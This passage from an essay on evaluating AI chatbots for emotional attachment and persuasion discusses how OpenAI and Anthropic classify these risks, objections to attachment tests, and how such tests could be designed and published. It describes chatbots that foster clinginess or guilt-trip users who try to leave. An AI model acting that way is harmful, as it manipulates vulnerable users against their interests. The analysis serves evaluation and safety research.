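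OpenAI took a different approach in April 2025, when *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the company's framework for severe risks. OpenAI planned to handle it instead through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected, and quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe as saying that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* lists self-harm and emotional reliance as separate areas of safety work. OpenAI therefore tests for both, but under different categories from persuasion, and this arrangement does not require it to test whether reliance makes persuasion stronger.

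According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the company's Frontier Compliance Framework covers harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. Grouping manipulation with catastrophic dangers makes sense for a propaganda campaign, but it would be easy to overlook a slow harm to a few people in every hundred thousand.

### Objections to testing for attachment

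One objection is that such tests would push developers toward colder chatbots and so deprive some lonely people of comfort. This objection is strongest against tests that score replies. Huang and colleagues based several of their rules on research into what makes people like and grow attached to each other, including sharing personal details, returning affection and agreeing, which friends also do. The researchers worked with attorneys involved in court cases over the deaths of young users, and they acknowledge that such cases are too few to establish the risk statistically.

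One answer is to measure how a chatbot affects users, counting benefits as well as harms in the same trial. A chatbot that made users fonder of it, less lonely and more willing to see their friends should score well. Evaluators can also penalise particular behaviours instead of warmth in general. A chatbot can be kind and still let users leave without making them feel guilty, as the wellbeing app Flourish did in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues.

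This answer works better for trials than for the quick automated tests that developers run on every new model. Developers can't follow anyone for a year in those tests, so they will continue to score replies. An evaluator could at least report warmth and clinginess separately, so that a developer who removed both would not get credit for removing the warmth.

The other worry is that companies would learn from the tests how to build stronger attachment. Researchers have to try features to find out which ones make people attached, and a company that wanted to keep users could copy the ones that worked. For example, it could aim for the moderate warmth that produced the most attachment in the four-week trial.

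Large companies can already learn this from their own users, with more people and without publishing anything, so public research probably helps regulators and the public more than it helps those companies. A small app could gain more from the research because it doesn't have millions of users to study. Researchers can limit that gain by publishing the effects on people while withholding the tuned models and exact instructions that produced the strongest bonds. Other researchers would then find it harder to check the results, but the same system that lets outsiders analyse private conversations could let them repeat the experiment under supervision.
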